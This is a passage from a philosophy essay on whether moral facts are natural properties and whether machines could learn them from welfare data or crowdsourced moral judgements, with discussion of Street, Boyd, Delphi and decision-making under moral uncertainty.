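$$\frac{P(I_1 \mid D)}{P(I_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid I_1)}{P(D \mid I_2)} \times \frac{P(I_1)}{P(I_2)}$$

The odds after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times better the first claim predicted the data than the second did. If $D$ is a record of people's welfare, both claims predict it equally well, so the middle fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

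Moral judgements can change the odds. Suppose someone judges that killing the young man would be wrong, and that her judgements about such cases are right 90% of the time. She is nine times as likely to make this judgement if the second claim is true, so naturalists who began with even odds should become 90% confident in it. But if she is right only half the time, her judgement shouldn't change their confidence. A learner with only welfare data would therefore have to be given the identity, while one that also had sufficiently reliable moral judgements might discover it.

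### Street's reply to naturalists

A naturalist can say that if goodness is an ordinary natural property, evolution could have equipped us to notice it, as it equipped us to notice fires and predators. Street asks how we know which natural property it is. Naturalists such as Sturgeon and Brink say we find out through moral theory, by starting from the judgements we are surest of, such as that Hitler was depraved, and trying to make them fit with one another and with science. We might conclude that depravity is having a psychology like Hitler's in certain respects. Street objects that we need further moral judgements to decide which respects matter, and that evolution has influenced those too.

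Street then offers the naturalist two options. If that influence was unrelated to the truth about identities, we may be carefully tracking one natural property when the moral facts are identical with another. If the two were related, our ancestors must have benefited from knowing which natural property goodness is. Street finds it unclear how such esoteric knowledge could have helped them reproduce.

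The second option sets the standard too high. Knowing that water is H2O didn't help anyone's ancestors leave more descendants, yet chemists discovered it using more basic abilities. Street accepts that astrophysics also grew out of more basic abilities, but asks which basic ability could have led to knowledge of value. A naturalist might reasonably suggest our ability to notice suffering and need, but someone can notice that a person is suffering without knowing that badness consists in suffering. Similarly, even if Artiga is right that our moral attitudes could have tracked the moral facts, we might still be unable to say which natural facts those were.

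According to *Darwinian Normative Skepticism*, the naturalist response is that there was selection *for* dispositions that were reliable about normative truth. Suppose a sieve lets only small marbles through, and all the small ones happen to be green. The sieve selects *for* smallness, even though we end up with green marbles. The naturalist needs goodness to be like the marbles' size, not their colour. Goodness is like their size if it is the property that our ancestors benefited from tracking, but whether it is that property is the question at issue. *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* concludes that the naturalist response is problematic.

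Naturalists could avoid Street's argument by letting our attitudes determine which property goodness is. She reads Railton's account of a person's good in this way. Suppose a fully informed Ann would want herself to want a long life. A long life is then part of her good, but it would stop being so if her attitudes changed enough. If attitudes determine the identity, a machine could learn it more easily, by studying people's attitudes. But Street classifies such views as antirealist. On these views, two communities with very different attitudes could identify goodness with different things and both be correct.

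### Boyd and the role of observation

Boyd accepts that moral inquiry starts from the beliefs we already have, but replies that science does too. Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, illustrates this with a chemistry professor. Her hunches about a new hypothesis are worth much more than a Stone Age hunter's, even if she can't say how she reached them, because they draw on years of training in theories that are approximately true. Boyd thinks moral intuitions can be evidence in the same way, and that ordinary moral reasoning can improve them.

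This requires many of our existing moral beliefs to be approximately true, which Street questions. It also requires something to do in ethics what observation does in science, since hunches checked only against other hunches can all be wrong. Boyd answers that observation does this in ethics too.

Evidence can clearly answer some moral questions. Suppose teachers beat their pupils because they believe it is good for the children. They could compare these pupils with others and find that beatings make children frightened and no better at learning. Observation would have corrected a moral belief. But the teachers already assumed that fear and ignorance are bad for children. The surgeon's case is harder because the two naturalists disagree about what matters, and watching what happens to the patients won't show which of them is right. So Boyd's method seems better at finding out what promotes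 human goods than at showing that wrongness depends only on those goods.

Boyd could reply that scientists, too, test large theories as a whole rather than one assumption at a time, and keep those that succeed. This is a good reply if we can recognise a successful moral theory without relying on the values in dispute. But if success means that people's needs are met, a theory on which only needs matter has an unfair advantage.

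In his work on science, Boyd considers the objection that many important advances grew out of deep errors in the background theories. This is awkward for realists who explain scientific success by the approximate truth of earlier theories, but encouraging for a moral learner, because it suggests that people can start from serious mistakes and still make progress. Chemists who believed in phlogiston found by weighing metals that they got heavier when they burned, which was hard to explain if burning released a substance. It is much less clear what in ethics could count as strongly against a theory that its supporters found attractive.

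Some writers think science has already settled the matter. Lenman discusses Sam Harris's *The Moral Landscape*, which claims that science can determine human values and defends a form of utilitarianism. Harris asks readers to compare a world where everyone is happy with one where everyone is miserable. Lenman points out that our preference for the happy world shows, at most, that well-being is *one* of the things we should value. Both of the naturalists arguing about the surgeon would share this preference, so it doesn't support either view.

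Harris also compares ethics with medicine, which pursues health without having to justify that goal. Lenman answers that nobody would listen to a doctor whose goal was to maximise the number of cancer cells in the world, but that our desire to be healthy explains this without any moral facts. He grants that if everyone had settled on utilitarianism, the remaining questions would belong to subjects such as economics, medicine and neuroscience, but he thinks it is a fantasy that we are anywhere near that point.

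### The dispute about machines

People who want machines to learn values from human behaviour face similar objections. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) warn against the naturalistic fallacy, by which they mean drawing a moral conclusion from premises with no moral content. For example, if few people tell the truth, it doesn't follow that lying is ethical. They call a system mimetic if it imitates what people do or what they say they value, and anchored if its designers tie it to values such as honesty and fairness.

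One of their examples is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They suggest that it might have learned to jostle people if it had been trained on a crowded street in New York. It learned polite behavior because its designers had chosen a place where people behaved well.

A designer could add the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues agree that a moral conclusion would then follow, but they reject the premise because most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. People also don't want to have all the values they observe in others, so it would be odd to want machines to have them all.

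The four-step argument doesn't commit this fallacy, because step 1 is a premise about wrongness. The charge shows that a developer must include this premise, but it doesn't show that the premise is false.

Anchored systems need moral premises too. Kim and colleagues describe an anchored system that they think needs no moral intuitions. Roughly, a plan is ethical only if you can rationally believe that your reasons would still apply if everyone who had those reasons acted on them. A man who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails the test, since shops would tighten security if everyone did this. A woman who shops at eight to avoid the queue has done nothing wrong, but she seems to fail too, because there would be a queue if everyone with her reasons came at eight. We might repair the test by describing her reasons differently, but we would be using our moral judgement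 to tell that it needed repair.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that moral realism wouldn't solve the problem of aligning machines even if it were true. Realists disagree about what the moral facts are, and realism gives no way to check whether a system has tracked them or merely learned from a biased sample of human behaviour. Realism would turn alignment into a problem of estimation, and Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone could solve it.

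Spizzirri is right that a method is missing, though it is a little unfair to expect realism to supply one, since realism about planets doesn't tell us how to observe them. A surveyor can estimate a mountain's height from a few angles because she knows how the angles depend on the height. To estimate wrongness from behaviour, we would need to know how behaviour depends on wrongness, and people who disagree about what wrongness is will disagree about that too.

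A more optimistic proposal is to use a machine to test whether moral knowledge can come from observation. Researchers would build an artificial scientist, perhaps without human emotions or biases, let it study the world, and inspect what it had learned. If it had learned something like "pain is bad", that would support the view that we can know moral facts the way we know scientific ones. If it had learned at most a summary of what people prefer, that view would become less credible. Researchers could then change the design and run the test again, which nobody can do with human history.

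Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone could interpret the results. The machine's internal states might not correspond to English words, and hundreds of them might roughly mean "murder". Critics also ask why its moral reasoning should lead to the truth. Philosophers have reasoned carefully about ethics for centuries, but one critic thinks their theories are all either disastrous if followed strictly, too vague, or dependent on their proponents' intuitions.

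Even if we could read the results perfectly, the test might not tell us much. A machine that had read human writing would have found "pain is bad" there. One that hadn't would probably still learn that people try to avoid certain brain states. A synthetic naturalist could say that it had learned about badness without having the word, as the villager knew about H2O, while a non-naturalist could say that it had learned only about pain. Both would have expected this result. It would be more surprising if many machines with very different designs, and no human writing to learn from, all began trying to relieve pain. That would need an explanation, but it might be something their designs had in common.

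### Moral judgements as data

Since welfare data can't identify the moral property, developers could also train machines on moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. Delphi gave the expected judgement on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model at the time. Its answers could depend on small details. For example, it classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

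Those scores are out of date. Sharadin (2024), in *Morality first?*, notes that the most advanced systems have rapidly improved at representing common-sense moral reasoning. But a higher score of this kind still shows only that a system is better at predicting people's judgements, which is how Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi's task.

Suppose the crowd is right about 90% of yes-or-no moral questions, and a system agrees with the crowd 92.8% of the time. The system could be right as little as 82.8% of the time, if all their disagreements are on questions the crowd gets right, or as much as 97.2%, if they are all on questions the crowd gets wrong. Sharadin makes the related point that systems that learn from human feedback can be trained to make whatever moral judgments we want, so they are less like scales than like a device that could come to give any reading for an object's weight.

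Jiang and colleagues don't claim that collecting opinions is enough. They cite John Rawls's view that ethics sometimes requires changing a theory to fit common sense and sometimes requires rejecting a common belief because it is unjust. Delphi does only the first. To do the second, a machine would need principles that there is some reason to trust more than popular opinion.

*Value learning for moral essentialists* suggests that a machine could learn the dispositions behind people's moral judgements instead of a list of their opinions. Maybe such a machine, sent back to the 1700s, would become an abolitionist, as some people did then. But other people with much the same dispositions owned slaves. Sympathy pulled people towards abolition, while self-interest and respect for custom often pulled them away from it. A machine that copied all these dispositions might end up on either side. Its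 designers would have to use their own moral judgement to decide which dispositions to strengthen.

### Whether wrongness has a learnable pattern

Learning from examples works only if the examples have something in common that the learner can find. McDowell doubted that wrong acts must have anything in common that an outsider could recognise. Someone with no sense of humour could study a list of jokes that a group of friends finds funny and still be unable to predict which new joke they would laugh at, because the jokes may have nothing in common except that they amuse the friends and people like them. McDowell thought moral words might work the same way, so that only someone who shared a community's concerns could see how to apply its moral words to new cases.

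Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that everyone learns moral words from a limited number of examples and applies them to new cases, where people often agree. If wrong acts had no pattern in their natural features, it would be hard to explain what we had learned. Even if the pattern is too complicated to write down, we could still recognise it, as we recognise faces without being able to say how.

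This reply makes it likely that people's use of the word "wrong" follows some pattern, and Delphi's success with new examples supports it. McDowell could still say that human learners manage because they already share the relevant concerns. Delphi presumably had no concerns, but the people who wrote its examples helped it a lot by picking out the details that mattered. The phrase "to please a child", for example, leaves out the weather and the colour of the bear. Learning from raw video of the same events would be a harder test. A pattern in people's judgements also doesn't have to match the pattern in which acts are wrong. A system could learn how the town that condemned marriages between people of different religions used the word "wrong", even if those marriages were not wrong.

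Sharadin worries that developers could miss the pattern by looking at morality on its own. He says that most attempts to teach machines about value start with moral values and leave others, such as humour, for later. This would make sense if different kinds of value mainly outweighed one another, but they can also strengthen or weaken each other. A joke at someone's expense may be funnier if the person is awful and less funny if everyone loves him.

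Jonathan Dancy defends a general view of this kind, called holism, on which a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another. Pleasure is a plausible example, since it usually makes an act better, but a torturer's pleasure seems to make the torture worse. A machine trained only on cases of innocent pleasure would learn to count all pleasure as good, and would pass any test of similar cases. Sharadin argues only that holism is a serious possibility, and that if it is true, training on morality first could distort what a system learns about morality. Ordinary benchmarks would be poor at detecting this distortion.

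Holism is also a problem for simple identity claims. If the value of pleasure depends on what it is pleasure in, then wrongness can't be the reduction of total welfare, at least if welfare is pleasure. A defender of the identity could answer that a torturer's pleasure is good but his victim's pain is far worse. The two views disagree about a torturer who believes he is hurting someone when his victim is an actor who feels nothing. His pleasure still seems bad to many people. Whether this counts as evidence depends again on how far we should trust such judgements.

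### Acting without knowing

Professional philosophers still disagree about these questions. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics each attracted roughly a third of respondents. About a third favoured a naturalist form of moral realism and about a quarter favoured non-naturalism. This disagreement doesn't show which view is right, but it does mean a developer would need a very good argument to be nearly certain of any one identity.

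*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* uses the example of a machine that believes the Golden Rule is a moral fact to illustrate the danger of certainty. Alice wants to eat cake and wants nobody else to have any. The machine assumes she must want for herself what she wants for others, and concludes that she doesn't really want cake. The paper recommends building machines that stay open-minded about whether moral facts exist. Such a machine could use a norm that people already share, such as fairness, and revise it as it learned more. This seems sensible, but the machine would still need to know what counts as evidence for revising the norm.

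An invented example shows what this uncertainty means for a machine that has learned about welfare perfectly. Suppose its developer has a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.5 that wrongness is the reduction of welfare. She has a credence of 0.3 in a second identity and 0.2 in a third. If the first is true, the machine's verdicts are right in every case. If the second is true, they are right in 80% of cases, and if the third is true, in 70%. The machine's expected accuracy is

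$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.88$$

An average of 88% sounds good, but the risk is uneven. Suppose that the second and third identities both reject the machine's verdict in 15% of cases. The rest of the figures then follow:

| Which rivals reject the verdict | Share of cases | Chance that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 100% |
| Only the third | 15% | 80% |
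| Only the second | 5% | 70% |
| Both | 15% | 50% |

In the last row, the developer can do no better than choose at random. The surgeon's case could easily belong in that row, since one rival might forbid the killing because the young man refused and the other because it breaks a rule that people need.

How much this matters depends on how bad mistakes are. If acting on a right verdict gains 1 point and acting on a wrong one loses 3, acting is worthwhile only when the verdict has more than a 75% chance of being right. A machine that acted on all its verdicts would have an expected gain of 0.52 points per case. Acting only in the first two rows would raise this to 0.68. Picking out those rows requires working out what the rival identities imply, so the machine would have to learn about consent and rules even if its developer thought that wrongness was probably just the reduction of welfare.

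More ratings wouldn't improve any of these figures, because the machine already makes no mistakes about welfare. The developer could improve them only by finding a reason to change her credences, perhaps by arguing with someone who thinks the surgeon should kill the young man.
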